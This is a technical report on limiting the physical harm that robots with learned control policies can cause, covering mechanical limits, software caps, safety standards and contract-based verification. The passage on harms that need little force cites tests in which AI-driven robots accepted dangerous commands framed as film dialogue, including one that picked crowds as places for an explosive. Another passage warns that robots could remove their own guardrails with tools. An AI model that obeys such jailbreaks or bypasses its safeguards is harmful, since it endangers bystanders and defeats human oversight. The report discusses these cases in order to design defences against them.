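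**End stops.** A robot arm with limited joint torque can still push very hard when it is nearly straight, because a straightening elbow acts like a car jack. For example, an arm with two 40 cm links and an elbow limited to 20 N·m can push with 100 N along the line from shoulder to hand when each link is 30 degrees off that line. At 5 degrees it can push with 574 N, and the force keeps growing as the elbow straightens. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that a rigid arm with the strength of their research robot could break a trapped person's upper jaw while still more than 27 cm short of full extension, even when moving slowly. In the two-link example, an end stop that keeps each link at least 15 degrees off the line would limit the force to 193 N and shorten the arm's reach by less than 3 cm.

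**Covers and shapes.** A cover cushions an impact only while it can still compress. The one in the first table needs a stiffness of about 3,300 N/m, and it compresses by 2.1 cm when the 8 kg arm hits at 0.5 m/s. If it can compress by at most 3 cm, it reaches that limit at about 0.7 m/s. At 1 m/s the peak force is then 224 N, compared with 141 N for a thicker cover of the same stiffness.

The softest material does not always make the safest cover. In *Kick it with Elasticity*, Haddadin, Laue and colleagues (2009) simulated a robot's elbow hitting a person's upper jaw at 3 m/s, with covers of many thicknesses and materials. A cover at least 4 cm thick could keep the force below 660 N, the fracture threshold they used, but only if its stiffness suited its thickness.

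Covers also do not stop a robot that keeps pushing. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports impact measurements on three robots with and without a protective skin. After a safety stop, one robot stopped exerting force on the measuring device, while another kept pushing against it.

A rounded shape spreads force over a larger area. A force of 71 N produces a pressure of about 18 N/cm² over 4 cm² of skin, but about 1,400 N/cm² under a 5 mm² corner. A single force limit therefore cannot cover both a padded forearm and a screwdriver.

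### What crash tests showed about soft joints

Roboticists had argued that springs in a robot's joints make collisions gentler because they separate the heavy motors from the light arm. Haddadin and colleagues tested how far this is true at a crash-test center of the German Automobile Club. Their research robot arm struck a standard car-crash dummy at 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m/s. The dummy measured the acceleration of its head, the forces on its neck and the compression of its chest.

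Every injury measure was in the lowest quarter of the range that European car-safety ratings mark green. The force on the head lasted 6 to 10 milliseconds, and the torque in the robot's joint began to rise only when the impact was practically over. The slight flexibility of the robot's gears and torque sensors was therefore enough to separate the motor from the collision.

They then simulated the impact with the robot's own joint stiffness and two softer ones. The Head Injury Criterion, a score based on how strongly and for how long the head accelerates, was 28.8 in all three cases. Collision detection did not help either, because the motors could not remove the arm's energy fast enough even when an acceleration sensor triggered the reaction almost instantly. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2010) also concluded, in *New insights concerning intrinsic joint elasticity for safety*, that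 extra joint elasticity does not reduce impact forces in full-scale robots whose joints already have some.

This result applies to hard, brief impacts. In the soccer study, Haddadin and colleagues simulated a robot leg kicking a person's abdomen at 7.5 m/s, with a reflected mass of 4 kg for the leg and 13 kg for the motor. The abdomen is soft, so the contact lasts longer than in a hard impact. With a joint ten times as stiff as the research arm's, the leg and motor hit almost as one mass, and the force clearly exceeded the 2,500 N limit used in car-crash tests. With the research arm's stiffness, the motor's contribution arrived about 50 milliseconds after the leg's, leaving the robot time to react.

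A robot cannot always soften its joints after contact begins. *Novel Supernumerary Robotic Limb based on Variable Stiffness Actuators* (2022) describes a wearable arm for people with paralysis on one side. In tests that drove its tip into a target, the stiff setting always produced the highest force. The arm needs 450 milliseconds to switch from stiff to soft, but a collision lasts less than 60 milliseconds, so the researchers found it safer to make the joint soft before contact.

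The crash tests also included three industrial robots, weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg, which hit a simplified copy of the dummy's head. As the two-mass formula predicts, the head-injury scores stopped rising with the robot's mass. Haddadin and colleagues concluded that a blunt blow to a free head at up to about 2 m/s is very unlikely to be life-threatening, whatever the robot weighs. They also warn that such scores come from car accidents and do not measure lesser injuries. Under cautious assumptions, a heavy robot could break most facial bones at 0.5 to 1 m/s.

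Trapping the head changes the result. In simulations of a robot striking the upper jaw at 2 m/s with the head held in place, the peak force was 1,200 N for the research arm and 23,600 N for the largest robot, both well above the 660 N that breaks the bone. At 1 m/s the research arm reached about 600 N, close to the 632 N that v√(km) gives for a mass of 4 kg and a stiffness of 100,000 N/m.

### When a soft joint stores energy

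A spring in a joint can also move an arm faster than its motor can. A spring with a stiffness of 200 N·m per radian, wound by 0.2 radians (11 degrees), stores ½ × 200 × 0.2² = 4 J. If it releases all of this energy into an arm with a reflected mass of 2 kg, the arm reaches 2 m/s. A softer spring stores more energy at the same torque, so a spring half as stiff, wound to the same 40 N·m, would store 8 J.

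A wound spring can add to the speed the motor gives the arm. If the motor alone moves the arm at 0.5 m/s, the spring can bring it to 2.5 m/s, which raises the peak force against a contact with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m from 71 to 354 N. Switching off the motor's power does not remove the energy stored in the spring.

Haddadin and colleagues measured the effect by having a leg with a spring joint kick a soccer ball. The motor swung the leg back, then reversed, and the spring released as the leg came forward. The motor turned at 200 degrees per second, but the leg reached 490 degrees per second. With an inertia of 0.57 kg·m², the leg had 21 J of kinetic energy at that speed, compared with 3.5 J at the motor's speed. The foot struck the ball at up to 6.65 m/s, compared with about 3 m/s with a rigid connection in place of the spring mechanism.

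Haddadin and colleagues also calculated that an ideal motor can double the leg's speed by driving at full speed for half of the spring's natural cycle, and quadruple it with one full back-and-forth movement. The limb can therefore move faster than the motor's speed limit. A policy that learned to throw or kick could discover the back-and-forth movement. The researchers judged a compliant joint more dangerous than a stiff one in the worst case.

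A mechanical stop on the spring can restore the limit. If the stop keeps the 200 N·m/rad spring from winding beyond 0.1 radians, the spring stores at most 1 J. The arm can then reach 1.5 m/s, including the motor's 0.5 m/s, which gives a peak force of 212 N. A verifier can check this bound from the spring, the stop, the arm's mass and the motor's top speed, without examining the policy. Lens and von Stryk (2012), in *Investigation of Safety in Human-Robot-Interaction*, took this approach with a lightweight arm called BioRob. They estimated the worst impact and clamping forces, including the effect of energy stored in the springs, without relying on collision detection.

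### Limits that software enforces

Software can also limit force, energy or distance, much as the runtime safety filters for obstacles do. It can adjust these limits to the task, which a clutch or an end stop usually cannot. But a software limit works only while the sensors, computer and motors are working.

Robots often imitate a soft joint in software by pushing the hand toward a target position as if a spring were pulling it there. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, a target 1 cm below a table's surface makes the hand press with 5 N, but a target 40 cm below makes it press with 200 N. Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *SHaRe-RL* that low stiffness alone cannot prevent excessive force when a policy commands distant targets.

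They added a separate force cap to a UR3e arm while it learned to plug in industrial connectors. The cap is 30 N in free space and shrinks as the measured contact force F grows:

cap = 30 × (a + (1 − a) × e^(−F/θ))

The engineers choose a and θ so that the force settles at 5 N during contact, and they have to check that it does. With a = 0 and θ = 2.79, the formula has an equilibrium at 5 N, but after a first contact at 30 N the cap would alternate between almost zero and 30 N from one step to the next. With a = 0.12 and θ = 1.70, the cap settles. Stranghöner and colleagues give a stability condition that rules out the first choice. Their proof assumes rigid contact, meaning that the measured force always equals the force commanded one step earlier.

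The cap limits only the motors' force and does not account for the arm's momentum. A 2 kg arm moving at 0.5 m/s would still exert about 71 N when it hit something with a contact stiffness of 10,000 N/m. The force sensor is also in the wrist, so it would not detect a person trapped behind the elbow.

Other software tries to prevent contact altogether. A *control barrier function* restricts a robot's commands so that a chosen quantity never falls below a threshold. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) bases this quantity on how close the robot and a person would get if the robot braked immediately. A camera tracks 18 points on the person's body. With the paper's settings, a robot moving at 1 m/s toward someone approaching at 1.6 m/s must start braking when they are about 1.5 m apart.

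If the program finds no safe command, the arm brakes as hard as it can. This method does not limit the force of a collision, so if the camera misses a person, only the body's physical limits protect them.

Which kind of limit is useful depends on how fast the harm happens. The crash tests showed that software is too slow to soften a hard impact lasting 10 milliseconds, but it can be very effective against slow squeezing. When Haddadin and colleagues simulated their research arm pressing a trapped head while straightening its elbow, collision detection reversed the arm before the force reached 660 N.

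### An energy check on a factory line

An *energy-bounding shield* is software that slows a robot before its kinetic energy exceeds the limit for a body part it might hit. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the energy limits of one such shield, SARA, to check a two-armed robot that solders cables to electric motors. The robot used learned policies for the tasks that needed adaptation. It worked without a fence on a production line for 5 hours and 10 minutes and produced 108 motors.

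A laser scanner and a neural network detected people. The robot slowed to 70 percent of its normal speed when someone came near and stopped when someone entered its workspace. Kim and colleagues calculated the highest kinetic energy at the end of each arm at the reduced speed, which was 0.295 J for the right arm and 0.167 J for the left. They then divided each value by the energy limit for each region of the human body, so a ratio above 1 means the energy exceeds the limit.

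| Body region | Limit (J) | Right arm, ratio | Left arm, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 | 2.68 | 1.52 |
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Lower arm | 1.30 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Upper arm | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Chest | 1.60 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Both robot arms pass for contact with the hand, arms and chest but fail for the face. Kim and colleagues did not consider contact with the face likely, because the ends of the robot arms stay between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, lower than average head height. That is reasonable for someone standing upright, but workers load and unload parts at the station every 12 to 15 minutes and may bend down to look at one.

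The researchers say that slowing to about 43 percent of normal speed would also satisfy the limit for the face. Because energy grows with the square of speed, the right arm would have 0.111 J at exactly 43 percent, slightly above the limit. Slowing to 42 percent would be enough.

The result depends on the scanner and its network. The same rule gives the right arm about 0.60 J at full speed, which exceeds the limit for the hand. If the monitor failed to detect someone, the ratios in the table would no longer apply.

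These energies were calculated from the robot's recorded movements and a model of its mass, not from measured impacts. They cover blunt contact with a person who can move away. Burns or punctures from the soldering iron on one of the arms would need a separate assessment, as would a hand trapped against the worktable. Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

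### Robots that look soft

People often judge how safe a robot is by its appearance. Pagliarani and colleagues propose three requirements for a trustworthy robot: it keeps physical risk within limits, people can anticipate what it will do, and they have an accurate idea of what it can do. Designers can work toward each requirement through the robot's body, control and communication.

For contact force, they define a safety margin:

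margin = 1 − (contact force / permitted force)

If the permitted force is 100 N, a 71 N impact has a margin of 0.29, and a 141 N impact violates the limit with a margin of −0.41. The framework requires the smallest margin over the whole contact, estimated cautiously when the person's movements are uncertain.

Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a robot that looks soft can still do harm through high speed, large reflected mass, sharp shapes, energy stored in its springs, or its own weight. They cite a caregiving study in which one short encounter with a soft gripper increased people's trust in robots. They therefore recommend comparing the forces people expect from a robot with the forces testers measure. Their framework is a research agenda, and its measures still need validation with real users and tasks.

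They name Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X as companies developing robots for places where people live and work, but do not compare the robots' masses, padding or contact forces. A claim that a humanoid is light, padded or driven by tendons does not by itself show that it is safe. Tendons can keep heavy motors out of the arms, but they can also stretch and store energy, and the motors still add to the reflected mass through their gears. To provide evidence of safety, a maker would have to publish the reflected mass and top speed of the hands, elbows and head, the thickness and stiffness of the padding, and the peak forces measured at those speeds against both free and trapped body parts.

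A humanoid with gentle arms can still fall hard. If a 30 kg robot topples and its center of mass drops by 0.7 m, it releases about 206 J, roughly 200 times the energy of the 8 kg arm moving at 0.5 m/s. Haddadin and colleagues cite drop tests with cadaver heads in which fractures usually did not occur below 50 J. A person under the robot might absorb only part of the energy, but stopping the whole fall within 5 cm of padding would take an average force of more than 4,000 N.

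*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and lists controllers that cope with falls among the recent trends. These controllers limit harm through software, and they may fail along with the balance controller if both use the same sensors or motors. Reducing the robot's size limits harm without relying on sensors or motors. A robot with half the mass and half the height would release about 52 J in the same fall.

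## Deciding whether a physical limit counts as safety evidence

A data sheet may give a robot's maximum hand force as 30 newtons whether the limit comes from a clutch, from weak motors or from a few lines of code. An assessor has to decide how much that figure proves about a robot whose policy nobody fully understands. The test proposed here is not part of any standard. It consists of four questions:

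- Does the bound hold for every command the policy could send?
- Can a tester measure it without access to the network?
- Does its failure show before someone gets hurt?
- Can a person, or the robot itself, remove or bypass it?

A limit with good answers to all four questions is evidence about any policy the robot might run, including a faulty or manipulated one. If one answer is bad, the limit may still be useful, but the assessor needs other evidence to address that question.

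### A clutch, a cover and a force cap

| Question | Slipping clutch | Soft cover | Software force cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds for every command? | Yes, for steady torque through the joint | Only below a certain impact speed | Only while the software, sensor and motors work |
| Measurable without the network? | Yes, with a force gauge | Yes, with an impact test | Partly, because someone also has to examine the control software |
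| Failure shows? | Early slipping does, seizing does not | Tears do, hardening does not | Only if something checks the sensor |
| Can be bypassed? | By overtightening | By removing it or holding a hard tool | By an update or a changed setting |

The clutch described earlier, set to 15 N·m, limits the steady force half a meter from the joint to 30 N if a spring carries the arm's weight. It does not limit impacts, so the assessor needs a separate limit on speed. A tester can check the clutch with the robot's computer switched off by locking the motor, pulling on the hand with a force gauge and reading the force at which the joint starts to turn.

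If the clutch wears until it slips at 10 N·m, the arm starts dropping heavy objects and its owner notices. Corrosion that raises the slipping point to 30 N·m is more dangerous, because the arm can then press with 60 N if the motor is strong enough, but it still does all its usual work and nobody notices the fault. The clutch therefore counts as safety evidence only if someone repeats the pull test at regular intervals.

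How well a soft cover limits force depends on the arm's speed. The 3 cm cover described earlier was fully compressed when an 8 kg arm hit something at about 0.7 m/s. The cover's limit holds for every command if the motor and gears cannot move the arm any faster, but if only software keeps the arm below that speed, the limit also depends on the software. Foam can also harden with age or cold. If this cover became twice as stiff, the peak force at 0.5 m/s would rise from 71 to 89 N, although the cover might look the same.

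The force cap that Stranghöner and colleagues added to a robot arm allows 30 N in free space and settles at 5 N during contact. If its force sensor stuck at zero, the program would apply the free-space cap during contact and allow six times the intended force. A tester can send extreme commands and measure the result, but cannot try every combination of command and fault, so someone also has to examine the cap's code, its sensor and the computer that runs it. That is far easier than understanding a VLA, but it gives evidence about a software safety function, which can fail in ways that a clutch cannot.

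Robots may eventually be able to bypass their own limits. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of AI in physical machines, warn that a system with access to its own hardware could remove its guardrails. Existing rules were written with people in mind. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, for example, requires that fixed guards be removable only with tools. This stops a person with bare hands, but a household robot may be able to use a wrench. A hand limited to 30 N can apply 15 N·m with a half-meter wrench, enough to turn many small bolts. An assessor should therefore compare the torque needed to open a housing with the torque the robot could apply using a tool.

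### How machine-safety standards rank these measures

Engineers have ranked protective measures for decades. Under ISO 12100, the general international standard for designing safe machines, a manufacturer first removes or reduces hazards through the design. Guards and other protective devices come next, and warnings about the remaining risks come last. The Machinery Regulation legally requires the same order.

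An arm too light and weak to injure anyone belongs to the first step. Fences belong to the second, and so do light curtains, which stop the robot when someone reaches in. The order makes sense because each step depends on more things going right than the one before. The arm stays light and weak even if a sensor fails, but a light curtain has to detect a person and stop the robot in time. A warning, the third step, works only if someone reads it and obeys.

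This ranking helps a designer decide what to try first, but an assessor still has to check the numbers, because a light arm with a screwdriver in its gripper may be more dangerous than a heavy one behind a fence.

ISO 13849 covers the parts of a control system that perform safety functions, such as a force cap or an emergency stop. Designers normally have to consider what happens when each part fails. The standard lets them exclude some faults, including mechanical ones, if they document the grounds. They may argue that a fault is technically improbable, or that general engineering experience or the particular application supports excluding it.

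Suppose a 6 mm steel pin stops an elbow from straightening. If the elbow's torque is 20 N·m and the pin is 2 cm from the axis, the pin carries 1,000 N. The shear stress is about 35 N/mm², and ordinary steel withstands several times that. A designer who also calculates the shock of the arm swinging into the pin could reasonably exclude breakage. A seized clutch would be much harder to exclude on a robot that works in a damp kitchen, where corrosion is common.

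Several requirements in the Machinery Regulation correspond to the four questions. Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions. The instructions must list, where appropriate, the parts that wear out and when to replace them. Protective devices must not be easy to bypass, and if one of their components fails or is missing, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start. A force cap with a single unchecked sensor would have trouble meeting this last requirement. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software against tampering, and the machine must keep evidence of any change to its software.

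### What happened when software replaced interlocks

The best-known case of software replacing a physical safeguard is the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs its history from lawsuits and government records. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier helped build the Therac-20, which had mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe operation and independent circuits to monitor the electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware protection.

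Hospitals installed eleven of the new machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, which caused deaths and serious injuries. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors because AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the number.

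In November 1985, after two overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, the Canadian Radiation Protection Bureau wrote to AECL, the manufacturer, to ask for additional hardware interlocks. Four more overdoses followed. In February 1986, AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that the overdose it had reported was impossible. The machines received hardware safeguards against software errors in 1987, as part of a recall.

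The Therac-20 contained the software error implicated in the Therac-25 deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks had prevented injuries. The two machines differed in other ways, so the comparison is not controlled, but accidents rarely provide a closer one. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, and that fixing each flaw as it appeared did not make the Therac-25 safe. They attribute the accidents to several causes, including management and reporting as well as software.

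The Therac-20's interlocks also hid the error, so nobody recognized it until after the Therac-25 accidents. A robot's clutch could hide a faulty policy in the same way, by slipping whenever the policy commands too much force. A counter that records every slip would let the operator see the problem, and the clutch would still work if the counter failed.

Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a look back at the accidents thirty years later, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. An assessor should therefore trace what makes each safeguard act. A brake that a spring closes when the power fails is different from one that closes only when the robot's computer sends a command, even if they look identical from outside.

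### Where the rules stand

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), divides robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions. It includes a test for the maximum force of each arm in Class I, and it covers mechanical, electromechanical and software-based limits on motion separately. The force test suits a robot with a learned policy because it measures the machine rather than the program.

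ISO/TS 15066 set maximum forces and pressures for robot contact with different regions of the human body, and it treated brief impacts and clamping separately. Most of its requirements are now in the second part of ISO 10218, which covers complete applications. ISO explains that collaboration between people and robots depends on the application, not on the robot alone, and the first part no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". An assessor should therefore know the tool and the task before accepting a contact limit.

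ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces that exclude the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult. A maker who applies its contact limits to a household robot would need to show that those limits also protect children and frail people.

Robots in homes and shops come under ISO 13482 instead. As of June 2026, a revised edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting formal approval. It will replace the 2014 edition and accounts for physical contact between people and robots.

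The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, says that the control systems of machines with "self-evolving" behavior must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". An end stop can enforce part of the movement space whatever the robot's control policy commands. But no similar physical limit can keep a general-purpose robot within its defined task, because the same arm movement may belong to a permitted task or a forbidden one.

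According to the European Parliament's summary, the Regulation also requires outside assessment of some products, including safety components with self-evolving behavior based on machine learning. A machine-learning system that detects people and slows the robot may fall into this category, but an ordinary clutch does not. Makers therefore have a practical reason to use a physical limit where one is good enough.

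Under a July 2026 amendment to EU law, the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, through further legislation due by August 2, 2028 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticizes the change and warns that AI increasingly performs functions once left to mechanical safeguards. EUROGIP notes that the change is meant to reorganize the duties rather than abolish them, but that its effect depends on the legislation still to come. Until that legislation takes effect, the Regulation's general safety requirements also cover AI in machines.

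China is preparing rules specifically for humanoids. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) reports that the industry ministry published a draft plan in August 2026 covering testing, safety and ethics. According to 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, the ministry invited comments in early December on proposals to write mandatory national standards, including one for mechanical safety and one for electrical safety. These proposals are only to start work on the standards, so they do not yet give an assessor any limits to apply.

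### Why a balancing robot has no simple safe state

When a conventional industrial arm malfunctions, the usual response is to stop it and cut the power. Brakes hold the joints, and the base is bolted to the floor. The Machinery Regulation normally requires the machine to cut off the energy supply to the motors involved once the dangerous movement has stopped.

Cutting the power to a balancing robot can cause an accident. Suppose the half-meter balancing robot is leaning by 1 degree when its power fails, leaving its ankle free to turn. Without friction, its lean passes 11.5 degrees after about 0.7 seconds. After that, restoring the power won't prevent a fall unless the robot takes a step.

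Brakes that lock every joint would help only if the robot were moving slowly. If this robot locks upright while moving forward at more than about 0.45 m/s, which is slower than most people walk, it tips over its toes.

In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) collected data on more than 160 humanoid models. The average robot is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and nearly all have hard surfaces. They warn that a robot of this size could trap a toddler or an elderly person when it collapses. If its center of mass drops by 0.75 m, the fall releases about 486 J. Anyone can check that figure without access to the network by weighing the robot and measuring where it balances. The measurement is sound evidence that a fall could be dangerous, rather than evidence that the robot is safe.

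The Machinery Regulation does not fit such a robot easily. Machines must be stable enough not to fall over, and a power failure must not create a hazard. The alternatives to cutting the power both depend on active control:

- A machine may stop with its motors still powered, if there is an operational reason and something monitors that it stays stopped.
- An emergency stop may trigger a protective movement, which for a humanoid could mean crouching or sitting down.

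Both alternatives may need the same motors, sensors and software that have just failed. A backup battery covers a loss of power but not a broken knee motor or an error in the balance controller. The Regulation also allows for cases where a machine cannot meet every objective given the state of the art. The design must then come as close as possible to meeting them, and the assessor has to judge whether it comes close enough.

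A wide wheeled base avoids much of the problem because the robot can stand still without power, and some humanoids already have one. Such a robot can't handle stairs or rough ground, but a tester can check its safe state by switching it off while it holds its heaviest permitted load with its arms stretched out.

ISO is writing a standard for industrial robots that have to balance as they move, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. ISO explains in its proposal that the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. In June 2026 the new standard was a committee draft, an early stage at which experts can still change it substantially. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists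 a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

The draft applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and leaves integrating complete applications to a planned second part. It therefore doesn't cover a humanoid in a home, even though people there may be less able than workers to get out of the way.

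### Harms that need little force

A robot can meet every limit on force and energy and still cause a serious injury. It may turn on a stove under a plastic bowl, hand someone the wrong medicine or carry a knife past a child. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives further examples, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, or mixing bleach and ammonia while cleaning.

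A force limit low enough to keep a robot from scalding or cutting someone would also make it too weak to help in a kitchen. A hand that can lift 3 kg can exert about 30 N, which is more than enough to lift a full kettle. A liter of boiling water gives off about 260,000 J of heat as it cools to body temperature, while an 8 kg arm moving at 0.5 m/s has a kinetic energy of 1 J. Limiting the robot's motors cannot limit this heat, because the motors do not supply it. If the hand presses a knife with the same 30 N, a piece of edge 2 cm long and 0.02 mm wide exerts a pressure of 7,500 N/cm².

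*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots need safeguards that take context into account. George Pappas, the paper's senior author, gives the example of hot water, which a robot may pour into a mug but not onto a hand. The arm can move the same way in both cases. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes the three defenses the paper proposes: explicit rules for the AI, safety checks at several stages of the robot's system, and training data that includes information about safety.

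Their concern has experimental support. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which AI-controlled robots rejected openly violent commands but accepted dangerous ones presented as dialogue for a film. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places for an explosive. *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (King's College London) reports that every language model in another study approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. That study used older models, so its results do not show how often current ones would do the same.

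The objection defeats any claim that a gentle robot is safe in general, but not a narrower claim, such as that a hand cannot press hard enough to break a finger. If that limit holds for every command, it also holds when someone uses a film script to get the policy to issue harmful commands. An assessor who cannot fully understand the policy can then rule out one kind of injury and concentrate on the others.

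Barez, who wrote the paper with Robey and Pappas, also wants protection that does not depend on the AI being right. He suggests zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake. The zones would usually need sensors and software to locate the person, so by the four questions they are more like the force cap than the clutch. The brake is physical, but it could make a balancing robot fall.

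Sinha and colleagues also see value in soft materials, which reduce the consequences of control failures, and ask whether designers could move more of the protection into hardware. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a combination of both approaches for Google's robot models, in which the AI judges context and separate low-level systems handle hazards such as collisions.

Physical limits are also less useful for more demanding tasks. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to help elderly people out of bed. A robot that can support a person's weight can also press with several hundred newtons, so that task's safety will depend mostly on how the robot uses its strength. The table shows how the division of evidence changes with the harm.

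| Harm | What the robot's body can limit | What evidence about the policy must show |
|---|---|---|
| Crushing a finger | Steady force and impact force | Little, if both limits are low enough |
| Falling on someone | Mass and height | How it keeps its balance and where it falls, tested with the real body |
| Scalding someone | How much water it can lift | That it pours only into a suitable container and stops if a hand gets in the way |
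| Cutting someone | Reach and speed, but not sharpness | That it keeps the blade away from people |
| Giving the wrong medicine | Almost nothing | That it matches the medicine and dose to the person, and stops if unsure |
| Starting a fire | Almost nothing | That it recognizes what is on or near the stove |

Network analysis can help show whether the policy represents a person or a label and whether this representation changes its commands. The assessor also needs trials that keep the movement the same but change the context, such as pouring toward a mug and toward an artificial hand. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every common-sense rule a household robot might break, so the trials will miss some.

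Physical limits outside the robot can prevent or reduce some of these harms. A locked medicine cabinet prevents the robot from taking the wrong bottle, as long as the robot has no key and cannot force the door. A stove with its own temperature cutoff limits the heat no matter who turns the knob. An assessor can ask the same four questions about the cabinet and the stove, but has to treat both safeguards as conditions of use, because another home may have neither.

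A missing sensor can also make safe behavior impossible, whatever the policy. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it. If the carton has no readable date and the milk looks normal, neither training nor network analysis will enable the robot to tell whether the milk is safe. The maker has to add a suitable sensor or leave the decision to a person.

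## Keeping the evidence valid when the body or the policy changes

A robot keeps changing after it passes an assessment. Its owner loads it with shopping, its joints wear, and its maker sends out new policy weights. Repeating every test and proof after each change would cost too much, so engineers need to know which evidence a change affects.

### One contract for the body and one for the policy

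*Assume-guarantee reasoning* splits a safety claim into a contract for each component. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020) defines a contract as a pair of sets, one of the inputs a component may receive and one of the permitted combinations of input and output. A component satisfies the contract if every permitted input leads to a permitted combination. The contract does not restrict what the component does with other inputs.

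The balancing robot could have these two contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Body, up to 11 kg | The ankle torque is K times the lean, with K between 55 and 65 N·m per radian | After a small push, the robot leans by less than 0.1 radians and returns to upright |
| Policy | The robot leans by less than 0.1 radians, and the sensor registers the true lean | The ankle torque is K times the lean, with K between 55 and 65 N·m per radian |

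The body's contract also requires a height of 0.5 m, a firm floor and some damping. At 11 kg, mgl is about 54, just below the smallest permitted K.

Each contract relies on the other, but the argument isn't circular because it moves forward in time. The robot starts with a small lean, so the first command is within bounds. The body then keeps the lean small until the next command, so that command is also within bounds, and so on.

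A 4 kg parcel breaks the body's mass limit. A soft mat breaks both the policy's assumption about the sensor and the body's requirement for a firm floor. A retrained policy with a K of 52 breaks the body's assumption about commands. With that policy, the robot still stays upright at 10 kg, so the broken assumption does not prove that the robot is unsafe, but at 11 kg it would fall. The engineer could keep the new policy by lowering the mass limit to 10.5 kg and proving the body's guarantee again.

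*Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021) points out that a component cannot restrict its own inputs. Any limit on those inputs therefore has to be among the assumptions in the component's contract. If only the policy keeps the ankle torque below 10 N·m, the body's contract has to assume that limit. A clutch in the ankle that slips at 10 N·m would let the body guarantee the limit itself, regardless of later changes to the policy's weights.

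Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose using contracts in this way for machines with large learned components. They argue that a component can be updated without verifying the whole system again if it still meets the same contracts and passes on information with the same meaning. They also want monitors to check the assumptions while the machine runs.

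Different contracts can rest on different kinds of evidence. In *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020) write contracts in logic for the parts of a robot's software, then check some parts by testing and others by proof. *ScenicProver* (2025) presents a tool that combines testing and proof for systems with learned components. The combined claim includes the uncertainty of each part. If the policy breaks its contract in at most 1 percent of tasks and the body in at most 2 percent, the robot can fail in up to 3 percent of tasks.

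### Five common changes

The table applies this reasoning to a robot with a learned policy. It is a proposal, not an established procedure.

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New payload | Bounds on commands for given readings; torque limits from clutches and motors | Balance, stopping distance and impact force with the load; policy tests if the cameras see the load |
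| Worn joint | Bounds on commands for given readings; the robot's mass | Friction, stiffness and sensor calibration; the proof, if a value has left its assumed range |
| Replaced cover | Torque limits; balance, if the mass is the same | Impact tests; policy tests if the cover looks different to the cameras |
| Retrained policy | Physical limits that hold for every command; measured mass and stiffness | Network analysis; bounds on commands; recordings and trials with the new policy |
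| Same policy on another robot | Bounds on commands for given readings | Everything that depends on the body, including what the sensors register and what each command does |

Wear can matter even when it makes a joint move more freely. The version of the balancing robot that smoothed its sensor readings relied on damping in its ankle, so it could fall once wear loosened the ankle, even with the same policy weights, mass and height.

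All of this depends on someone noticing the change. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a release manifest for a fleet of robots that handle vials. It lists the model weights, sensor processing, command units, controller settings, motor software and supported hardware versions. It also links each robot to its own camera, tool and force-sensor calibration, because one robot's values may be wrong for another with the same parts.

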